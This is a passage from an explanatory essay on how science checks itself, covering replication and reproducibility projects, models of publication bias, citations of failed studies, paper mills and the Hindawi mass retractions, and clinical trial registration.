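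Statistical significance is a reasonable guide to whether an effect exists at all, and by that test about half of the replications succeeded. The fall in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 is more useful to a policymaker who needs to know how large the effect is, since many of the "successful" replications also found a smaller effect than the original.

Lack of data limits even reproducibility checks, which were supposed to be easy because they require only the authors' own data and a description of what they did. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, could get the authors' data for only 144 of the 600 papers they looked at (24%). They rebuilt the datasets for 38 more from source data. They reproduced the results of 105 papers at least approximately, which is 73.5% of those they tested but only 17.5% of the 600.

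The success rate depended heavily on what the original authors had shared. When they had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely, according to the Center for Open Science. When the team had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, these rates fell to 38% and 11%. A failure in this second group might be the fault of the original authors or of the team trying to guess their steps. Miske and colleagues note that errors in the papers themselves can come from coding mistakes, faulty transcription or poor record keeping.

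*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of one claim from each of 100 papers, with at least five analysts per claim working independently and choosing the analysis they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within a narrow band around the original, although 57% did when the band was four times as wide. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Competent analysts can therefore agree that an effect exists but give noticeably different estimates of its size.

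Another SCORE team combined the evidence and found that the various measures of credibility were only weakly related, so passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others.

### How much a failed replication proves

A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, the team may make a mistake, or the effect may depend on a detail of the original setting that nobody recognized as important. Tyner and colleagues accept these possibilities and say their results are not sacrosanct.

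Most of the failures are unlikely to be due to chance. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Even if the true effects were only three-quarters as large, the typical chance was 94.5% for replications with new data and 83.7% for those with existing data. But many of the effects could still be real and much smaller than first reported, and a replication can easily miss an effect a quarter of the claimed size. So although about half of the claims failed to replicate, fewer than half may be false.

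Unrecognized differences are harder to rule out, because critics can nearly always find one afterwards. In the cancer project, a team retesting a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, could not get all of the original cell lines. Reviewers who approved the plan did not object to using other lines of the same disease. Reviewers later suggested that the substitution explained the negative results and asked the team to label the study "inconclusive", but the team declined. The explanation could still be right, but testing it would take a separate experiment, and the reviewers' earlier silence is a reason to doubt that the difference was obviously important.

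A finding can be wrong even if it replicates, because a new team that copies a misleading measure from the original study will get the same wrong answer.

Another objection is that SCORE retested only positive results. Some results are positive partly through luck, and luck does not usually repeat, so selecting positive results guarantees some decline. To see how much this selection mattered, Tyner and colleagues went through 200 papers and recorded every relevant outcome, significant or not. Of 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6%) were significant, so requiring a positive result excluded only about a tenth of the published claims. The larger selection probably happened earlier, when authors and journals decided what to publish, and it affects ordinary readers as much as it affects SCORE.

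Practical limits also shaped the sample. Tyner and colleagues started with a random sample of papers, but a replication went ahead only if they could find a team with the right expertise, money and equipment. Psychology rose from 24% of the papers sampled to 35% of those replicated, while the shares of education and political science fell. Correcting for this shift by weighting each field's success rate by its share of the original sample only raises the overall rate from 49.3% to 49.8%. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, which had only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could be due to chance.

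However, reweighting can't correct for selection within a field. A cheap online experiment is easier to repeat than a study that follows families for a decade. Tyner and colleagues point out that expensive studies could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or the same. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and SCORE's figure best describes studies that other people can feasibly repeat.

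Success rates did not change significantly with the year of publication (P = 0.14). This is weak evidence of stability, because with only 164 papers over ten years, about 16 a year, the test could easily miss a moderate rise or fall. Data sharing became more common over the decade, but among the papers that Miske and colleagues could test, newer ones were no more likely to reproduce. SCORE also covers papers only up to 2018, before many journals tightened their data-sharing rules and before AI systems could write papers.

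### How much can be retested, and at what cost

SCORE can also be read as a measure of verification capacity. From 3,900 sampled papers, the organisers made 1,500 eligible for replication. Teams started on 198 and finished 164, which is 4.2% of the sample, or 10.9% of the eligible papers. Teams completed 83% of the replications for which they had drafted a plan. Most of the loss came before any work began, because it was difficult to match papers with people who could repeat the studies.

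Coverage was higher where the organisers concentrated their effort. In the first phase they randomly chose 600 papers and eventually replicated 139 of them, or 23%. Even with hundreds of willing researchers and a military research budget, they left more than three-quarters of the papers unreplicated. Science could replicate a larger share than this, since SCORE needed only enough replications to test its predictions, and its members were also doing other kinds of checks.

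The programme started in 2019 and published its main results in 2026, about seven to seventeen years after the papers it examined. Nature published the replication paper thirteen months after it was submitted. A student who relied on one of the 2009 findings could have finished a doctorate and started supervising others before the results appeared.

The cancer biology project kept unusually detailed records of its time and spending. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that a replication took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Designing the experiments took 30 weeks, running them took 90, and peer review of the plan and then of the results took another 41. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. The project planned 193 experiments, which would have cost about $10 million at that price, but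 completed only 50.

A good deal of this effort went into finding out what the original researchers had done. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to write a protocol without asking the authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors were no help or did not reply, and the project could not get any original data for 68%. One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA that the experiment needed, but after more than a year the legal agreement was still unfinished and the replication team made its own. Another team tried to repeat a finding that killing certain blood-vessel cells shrinks brain tumours. It gave up without testing the claim because it could not get enough of the cancer cells to carry the necessary gene, even with new materials and suggestions from the original authors.

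The time and money that verification takes therefore depend largely on how authors write up their work. Omitting a protocol saves the author an afternoon but may add months to a replication. If authors had recorded their methods and deposited their materials, the same budget would have paid for more replications.

Outside such special projects, replication is rare. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a count in which replications made up 1% of the studies published in 100 leading journals. If each replication tested a different paper, roughly one paper in a hundred would be retested. The count depends on how replication is defined, because some authors also use the term for a new experiment on the same idea. The FORRT Library of Replication Attempts, a database covering many fields, includes just over 1,000 attempts, according to SIPS's *Do Replications Influence the Impact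 of Original Claims?* (2026), a conference abstract. The New York Times (2026), reporting on SCORE, puts the world's output at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year.

Low coverage would matter less if researchers retested the findings that people use most. In their simulation, Lewandowsky and Oberauer assume that researchers replicate only findings in roughly the top tenth by citations. They note that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, so little is lost by not retesting them. But in medicine, where errors can harm patients, even highly cited findings are not reliably retested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24 of them, though its criteria may have excluded some useful follow-up work.

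Researchers have little professional reason to replicate published work. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, recently failed to replicate an AI paper, and a journal rejected the report for lack of novelty. The New York Times reports that the US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and start a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, a biochemist who once directed one of the agency's institutes, considers the plans naive. He argues that the plans need expensive, long-term commitments, and that a journal for replications won't make universities value them in hiring.

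### How false claims become accepted

A false paper might do little damage if later studies exposed it. Most important claims rest on several experiments, and a false claim would probably fail some of them. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modeled when further experiments would fail to expose a false claim.

In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Each test gives a positive result with probability α if the claim is false, and a negative result with probability β if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers start out undecided and update their belief after each published result using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They use the correct error rates but don't realize that some negative results are missing.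 Testing stops when they are close enough to certain to accept the claim as fact or discard it.

Each published result changes the odds that readers give to the claim:

- a positive result multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/α;
- a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α).

With a false-positive rate (α) of 0.05 and a false-negative rate (β) of 0.4, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12, and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.42. If the claim is false and researchers test it 200 times, they will get on average 10 positive and 190 negative results. If journals publish all the positives and 20% of the negatives, readers see 38 negatives, and the odds fall by a factor of about 3,000. If journals publish only 10% of the negatives, readers see 19, and the odds rise by a factor of about 4,500, so readers become convinced of a false claim even though most published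 results are negative. (In the full model, testing would stop well before this point.)

The two forces balance when

ρ = α ln[(1 − β)/α] / ((1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/β]),

which gives about 15% for these error rates. Below that, each new publication on average strengthens belief in the false claim. Because chance also plays a part, Nissen and colleagues report a slightly higher safe level: with these rates and a demanding standard of proof, false claims tend to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

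Real publication rates for negative results can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies. They published only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative, and presented another 5 as positive. Even a field with official registration can therefore publish negative results as negative at about an eighth of the rate for positive ones, though this doesn't mean that antidepressants don't work.

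In the model, requiring more evidence before accepting a claim often fails to fix the problem. Readers wait for more results, so the outcome depends less on early luck and more on whether the average published result raises or lowers their confidence in the claim. If journals publish too few negative results, the average published result favors a false claim, and a stricter standard makes readers more likely to accept it. This happens when α is 0.25 and journals publish less than about 30% of negative results.

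Flexible analysis makes this worse. Suppose β is 0.2 and researchers state a false-positive rate of 5%, but try enough variations of the analysis to raise the actual rate to 25%. By the formula's logic, the break-even share of negatives rises from about 9% to about 59%, because readers still treat each positive result as strong evidence.

True claims almost always become accepted in the model, so the main danger is that false ones will be accepted too. The model may exaggerate that danger, since real readers sometimes suspect that negative results are missing and discount the results they see. Journals may also become more willing to publish a negative result once a claim is popular and contradicting it is newsworthy. For example, early papers on whether symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates all reported strong associations, and negative findings appeared later. When Nissen and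 colleagues let the publication rate for negative results rise with belief in the claim, false claims became accepted much less often.

Systematic replication helps for the same reason, provided the results are published whatever they show. In the cancer project, the journal eLife reviewed each plan before the experiment and agreed in principle to publish the outcome. It then accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies that the teams submitted. A few such replications of claims that are close to being taken for granted could supply negative results where they are most needed.

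### Whether people stop citing what fails

Readers in the model see every published result, but real readers may never come across a failed replication. Citations give some idea of how often they see one. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* tracked citations of 98 articles that were published in selective psychology journals in 2008 and retested by other researchers in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, too little to distinguish from no change. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

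Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect in a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years, with the reduction growing over time. The two results are compatible, since a slow decline would be hard to detect in a smaller sample. Even on the larger estimate, the papers kept about 86% of their expected citations.

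Papers that fail to replicate may also be cited more from the start. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found in Science Advances that non-replicable papers receive 16 more citations a year than replicable ones, according to Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations*. Lab Manager reports that the gap remained after the replication results came out. Lewandowsky and Oberauer, by contrast, found that citations do not predict replicability. Only 1.3% of psychology articles receive more than 50 citations in three years, so a few famous papers can greatly change an average. Neither result supports treating a high citation count as a sign that a finding has been checked.

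Citation counts include articles that criticize a finding as well as those that rely on it, so some of the remaining citations may be criticisms. But if fewer than 3% of citing articles mention the replication, very few can be reporting its result.

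## Paper mills and the correction of published fraud

Unlike a failed replication, a retraction withdraws the original paper. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten papers. Much of this batch retraction involves paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them.

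### What a paper mill sells

Paper mills exist because many researchers and doctors need publications to advance their careers. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China, in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write their papers, or written papers for others. Some employers count only papers in journals that a major index, such as Web of Science or Scopus, has vetted and listed, so customers need a place in a listed journal as well as a manuscript.

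Mills appear to produce manuscripts quickly by using templates and changing only the technical terms. They also invent data and reuse figures, according to Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of batch production in 2,213 articles that commenters on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, had linked by duplicated images. The articles fell into clusters, nearly all of them concentrated in a few years and a few publishers. One would expect this pattern if a mill draws on a fixed bank of images and places many papers at once.

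A mill can sell each author position on a manuscript separately. Abalkina (2021), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, lists other services, such as finding co-authors, submitting the manuscript and handling revisions. The Russia-based mill in the study had customers at more than 300 universities in at least 39 countries. Prices can rise with a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. Sellers can operate quite openly. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) described a company named Springer, unconnected with the publisher, that had offered authorship for sale until the news site wrote about it.

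Brokers connect mills with journals. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow one broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later removed a third of the Scopus-listed journals ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all active Scopus journals. After Scopus removed one group of journals, ARDA replaced them with new ones in May 2021. Many papers in these journals were plainly off topic, such as an article on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

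A paper mill that guarantees publication can keep that promise more easily with help from inside the journal. PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues tested whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or drew comments on PubPeer. They also looked for authors whose papers went to these editors unusually often. They flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The method somewhat exaggerates this concentration because it selects editors with many retractions. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted, and one group of them sent most of their own submissions to each other. Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether commercial mills or informal circles of colleagues were behind these patterns.

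Ordinary peer review is poorly suited to stopping paper mills. Reviewers usually take the data on trust, and a template paper gives them little reason for suspicion because it reports a routine experiment with a plausible result. If the editor is complicit, the paper may never get an independent review.

### How fast the problem is growing

Richardson and colleagues combined several expert-compiled lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. Experts usually find such papers by searching for similarities that unrelated articles shouldn't have. The table compares the doubling time for the number of these papers with the doubling times for three other counts. A count that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(10/T) in ten years.

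| | Doubling time (years) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper mill products | 1.5 | 102-fold |
| Articles later retracted | 3.3 | 8.2-fold |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 | 6.9-fold |
| All publications | 15.0 | 1.6-fold |

If the first two rates held for ten years, the number of suspected mill papers per retracted paper would grow about twelvefold (102/8.2). Journals retract papers for many reasons, though, so this ratio does not show what share of mill papers they retract. Of the 29,956 suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a publication database, journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%). Extrapolating from current trends, the researchers expect journals to eventually retract only about 25%.

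The projection is unlikely to hold for a decade. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. If mill papers start at 3% and double every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubles every 15 years, mill papers would equal the entire literature in about eight and a half years. Their growth would have to slow well before then, if only because mills would run out of customers and journals.

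The 1.5-year figure may also be too short, because it depends on how hard people look for fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread and only recently begun to be detected. They have some evidence that detection effort isn't the whole explanation. In several closely related areas of RNA biology, journals published corrections for similar shares of papers, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) in cancer. If some areas had more retractions only because readers examined them more closely, the correction rates should have differed too. But this comparison is between fields, so the growth rate could still reflect more searching over time.

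Scancar and colleagues reduced this problem by applying the same test to every year. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 9.87% of them overall, but the share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, which implies a doubling about every five years.

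This slower rate may also be inaccurate. In validation tests, the model wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the genuine papers, so false alarms could account for all the papers it flagged from the early 2000s, and the real growth could be steeper. Most of its training papers were published since 2013, so it may also miss older templates. Both studies suggest that mill papers have multiplied much faster than the literature as a whole, but how much faster remains uncertain.

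### From a report to a retraction

Correction often starts with science sleuths, independent volunteers who look for signs of fabrication in published papers, such as the same image in papers about different experiments. They post what they find on PubPeer or write to the publisher. According to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report by the publishers' association STM, the publisher's integrity staff then gather evidence, consult the journal's editors and contact the authors and their institutions. The journal can then correct the paper, retract it, or publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while a question remains open.

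Clear cases of plagiarism may take only weeks to resolve, according to STM, but disputed cases with several authors or a university investigation can take months or years. Publishers also work under legal and privacy constraints. Some sleuths have faced threats of legal action.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) measured the delay from publication to retraction for 46,087 retractions. The median was 41 days at IEEE, 480 at Hindawi, 558 at Elsevier, 643 at Springer Nature, 940 at Wiley and 1,568 (more than four years) at PLoS. These delays include the time before anyone noticed a problem, so they don't show how quickly a publisher acts on a report. They also leave out bad papers that journals haven't retracted, including some they will retract much later. IEEE retracted papers quickly but explained little, giving limited or no information for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions.

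Misconduct has tended to take longer to correct than honest error. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites two studies, from 2006 and 2011, in which retractions took an average of 28.4 to 39.6 months for misconduct, compared with 22.7 to 24.0 months for honest mistakes. Authors who have made a mistake may request the retraction themselves, but those who bought a paper have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence.

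Many reports never lead to a retraction. Journals had retracted 34.1% of the articles in Richardson and colleagues' network of duplicated images, although the same image in two different studies implies that at least one of the studies did not happen as described.

People may use these papers in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, which found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. This counts against Mastroianni's view that bad papers barely matter.

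### Mass correction at Hindawi

The largest clean-up so far took place at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021 for $298 million, according to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*. Hindawi had grown partly by publishing special issues, which are collections of papers on one topic under a guest editor. The guest editor could propose the issue, solicit the papers and oversee their review, so a mill could control most of the process by controlling this one person.

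Hindawi's *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023) explains how paper mills exploited special issues. A mill would invent or steal a researcher's identity, or pay a real researcher, and propose a special issue on a topic broad enough to fit almost any manuscript. It would then submit papers that looked legitimate to non-experts, have fake or compromised reviewers write reports, and get the guest editor to accept the papers. Sometimes it also charged researchers with genuine papers for faster publication.

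*Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports that the sleuth Nick Wise investigated Hindawi's *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, whose output had expanded, and warned that publishers should treat a tenfold increase in a journal's articles as a warning sign. Hindawi's staff found other signs in the review records, including identical text in different reviews, a few people who reviewed a great deal, and reports returned extremely quickly. The first batch of retractions covered 511 papers in 16 journals, according to *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (Retraction Watch, 2022).

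Hindawi paused all special issues on 14 October 2022. It then faced thousands of suspect papers, too many for journal editors to investigate one at a time, so in early 2023 it developed a faster procedure. At least two trained assessors, usually contractors with doctorates, completed a questionnaire on each paper, and a third settled disagreements. They looked for six kinds of evidence, including irrelevant citations, incoherent passages and signs of manipulated review. Hindawi combined their answers with software checks and PubPeer comments to score each paper, and retracted those above a threshold.

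This was quick mainly because Hindawi lowered its standard of proof. It retracted papers on the grounds that someone had undermined the publication process and it could no longer vouch for them, whether or not their results were wrong. Showing that a result was wrong might have required a replication, and the cancer biology project spent nearly four years on each of those. The lower standard probably led Hindawi to retract some genuine papers, especially from authors who had paid only for speed. But it let Hindawi retract more than 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023).

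By early 2026, 11,486 Hindawi papers had been retracted, by Oppenlaender's count. That is 320 for every 10,000 papers Hindawi had published, compared with about 4 per 10,000 at Elsevier. A retraction rate depends on how willing a publisher is to investigate as well as on how much fraud it has published, so these figures don't show that Hindawi's papers were 80 times as likely to be fraudulent.

Wiley estimated that the affair cost it $35–40 million in revenue in a single financial year, and it dropped the Hindawi name. This might lead other publishers to screen more carefully, or it might discourage them from looking closely at what they have already published.

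Hindawi and one of its critics disagree about whether it acted promptly. Hindawi says its staff spotted suspicious patterns at around the same time as outside researchers. The critic, writing as jamesclaims in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, replies that reports showing obvious paper mill activity in its journals had been public well before then. If so, Hindawi's slowness to act on what others had already found caused more of the delay than the difficulty of detecting the fraud.

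### An opponent who adapts

Paper mills learn from what gets through, so a check that works well when a journal introduces it may soon work less well. Honest mistakes don't change in response to checks, so a journal that starts recalculating authors' statistics will catch about the same share of honest mistakes next year as this year.

Journals began checking for plagiarism with software that compares submissions with published text. Some authors responded by running copied passages through a program that swaps words for synonyms, which produced what sleuths call tortured phrases. One retracted paper mentioned "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes. The odd wording evaded the plagiarism software but gave sleuths something new to search for. IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained such phrases, according to Retraction Watch's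 *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). Newer language models can paraphrase without leaving this trace.

Mills can also submit rejected papers to other journals, so a large share of their papers can be published even if each journal catches most of those it receives. Suppose every journal catches 90% of mill papers and the journals decide independently. A manuscript sent to seven journals then has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of being accepted by at least one. Honest authors resubmit rejected papers too, but mills may send the same manuscript to several journals at once, and Scancar and colleagues think mills probably favour journals that have accepted their work before.

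It is also hard to know how well a check is working. The BMJ knew which errors it had planted in its test papers, but tools for detecting mill papers are trained on papers already caught. Scancar and colleagues' model identified 87% of known mill papers in its tests, but nobody can calculate its success rate against undetected mills.

Some journals and publishers respond by keeping their checks secret. Three journals are testing Scancar and colleagues' model on cancer manuscripts and don't tell authors when it flags a paper, so that mills can't adjust their templates. Hindawi likewise left details out of its retraction notices, partly to avoid informing the mills. But an innocent author can't easily answer evidence the publisher won't disclose, and other researchers can't judge whether the decision was right.

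Another approach is to use checks that are hard to cheat even when everyone knows the rules. Hindawi recommends independently verifying the identity of everyone involved in publishing a paper. This would stop invented guest editors and reviewers, though not real ones who take money. In *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer (2025) favours looking for suspicious ties between authors and editors. A mill can easily rewrite a manuscript but would find it harder to replace its contacts at a journal.

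### What publishers have tried

Publishers now put much more effort into screening than they did ten years ago. STM reports that some have integrity teams of more than 100 people, and that one publisher used a new tool to screen over two million submissions in eight or nine months. Publishers check manuscripts when they arrive, during review and before acceptance. The STM Integrity Hub, which has 49 member organisations, lets them share tools and spot patterns across publishers, such as the same manuscript being submitted to several journals. United2Act, a campaign against paper mills that began in 2023, has 58 signatory organisations.

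STM's report describes this work in detail but does not measure how much fraud it prevents. Richardson and colleagues report that some publishers say up to one in seven submissions probably comes from a mill, so effective screening could stop many fraudulent papers. But a rejected manuscript can go to a publisher with weaker checks, and STM acknowledges that its joint initiatives reach only a limited share of the world's thousands of publishers.

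False alarms also limit how much screening can do. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of manuscripts come from mills, about 30% of the papers their model flags would be genuine. If only 2% do, the same error rates imply that about 70% would be. Reports of the share at different journals range from 2% to 46%. Skilled people therefore have to examine each flagged paper, and many journals already lack enough of their time.

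The most hopeful evidence comes from the cancer literature, where the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly over the next two years. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers' efforts may be working, mills may have switched to new templates with the help of AI, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Only the first would be good news, and the data aren't enough to tell which is correct.

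Removing a journal from an index hurts mills more, because their customers need listed journals. But Richardson and colleagues found that Web of Science and Scopus each remove only about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. Dealing with what a delisted journal has already published can also take years. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, put the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 and was still investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

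Richardson and colleagues argue that detection, investigation and punishment should be separate jobs, and that no one with a stake in the result should do any of them. Mills have offered editors money, and a university that investigates its own staff risks its reputation. *Ceramics International* has taken a step in this direction. *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the journal retracted 56 papers in July and August 2026, for reasons that included overlapping images and suspicious changes in authorship. An independent expert in the field requested more than 50 of the retractions.

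## Fields and journals where checking improved

Most replications and retractions come after publication and cover only a small share of papers. But medicine, human genetics, psychology and economics have each introduced an earlier check, and their published results changed afterwards. The view that verification always falls behind has some theoretical support, and these cases are a useful test of it.

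### Why replication alone may not be enough

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that poor methods can spread without anyone being dishonest or deliberately careless. Laboratories that publish more win more jobs and students, and the students take their mentors' methods with them, so careless methods become more common if they produce more papers. They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure did not rise over that period, although statisticians kept asking for larger samples.

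Their simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts an effort e, from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives. Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Careful work takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given period is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, so a laboratory publishes h(0.1W + 0.9α) papers per period on average. With W = 0.8, carelessness pays very well:

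| Effort (e) | False-positive rate (α) | Chance of starting a study (h) | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.62 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.76 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.00 | 68 | 88% |

In each period, one of the older laboratories closes, and a new one copies, with small changes, the methods of the most successful laboratory in a random group of ten. Over many periods, effort falls to its minimum.

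Smaldino and McElreath then added replication under favorable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost the value of 100 new papers. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful laboratories could score higher on average, but the highest scores went to a few careless ones that avoided a failed replication by luck. The top laboratories started most of the new ones, so their methods spread.

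Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reached a less gloomy result by assuming that effort also improves a laboratory's choice of hypotheses. In one simulation, laboratories that worked harder could raise the share of their hypotheses that were true from 1% towards 25%. Careful methods survived even without replication, because careless laboratories tested more false ideas and had less to publish. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, methods worsened as before. Careless methods could always win out, depending on where a field started. Replicating only 1% of the time widened the conditions under which careful methods lasted.

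Neither model describes a particular field. In both, journals reject all negative results on new hypotheses, and checking starts only after publication. Real institutions can change both rules.

### Registering clinical trials

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes for a useless drug, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one statistically significant difference by luck. If the researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they can report a success.

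Registration removes this choice by making researchers publicly name the main outcome in advance. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made it a condition of publication that trials be registered before they begin (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). Registering costs little compared with running a trial, and an editor can check the main outcome by comparing the manuscript with the registry entry.

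The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, adopted registration early. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 of the institute's large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

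Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, which is close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo. Unpublished trials are an unlikely cause, because the institute publishes nearly all its large trials. The later trials did use different outcomes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 earlier trials judged success by an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, about 7 of 14 showed a benefit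 before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so the choice of outcome doesn't explain the fall.

Better routine care is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall, since it leaves a new drug less room to help. The institute also became more involved in designing trials. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around that time. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

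Other parts of medicine comply less well. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that researchers had registered only 249 of 362 trials (69%) in advance in gastroenterology and hepatology journals from 2017 to 2021. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* looked at trials whose authors had registered late. Authors answered the journal's question about registration for 72 of these trials, and for 60 they wrongly said that they had registered in time. Most trials without proper registration appeared in other journals after The BMJ rejected them, and about two-thirds of those journals claimed to follow the medical editors' recommendations.

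US law also requires many trials to post their results on the registry within a year of finishing. The Food and Drug Administration found that 29.6% of eligible studies had not done so, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, but it has issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

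### From candidate genes to the whole genome

Geneticists studying depression used to pick a candidate gene, one they suspected on biological grounds, and test whether a variant of it was more common in patients than in healthy people. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reported that by 2013 a search for such association studies returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes but had few robust findings. Five meta-analyses combined studies of the same variant in a serotonin gene, and only three of them found a significant link with depression.

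Genome-wide association studies test common variants across the whole genome at once. A million tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50,000 positive results by chance. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants, and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This lowers the expected number of chance findings across the genome to 0.05. An editor can apply the threshold by checking the reported p-value. Leading journals also came to expect an association to appear again in an independent sample.

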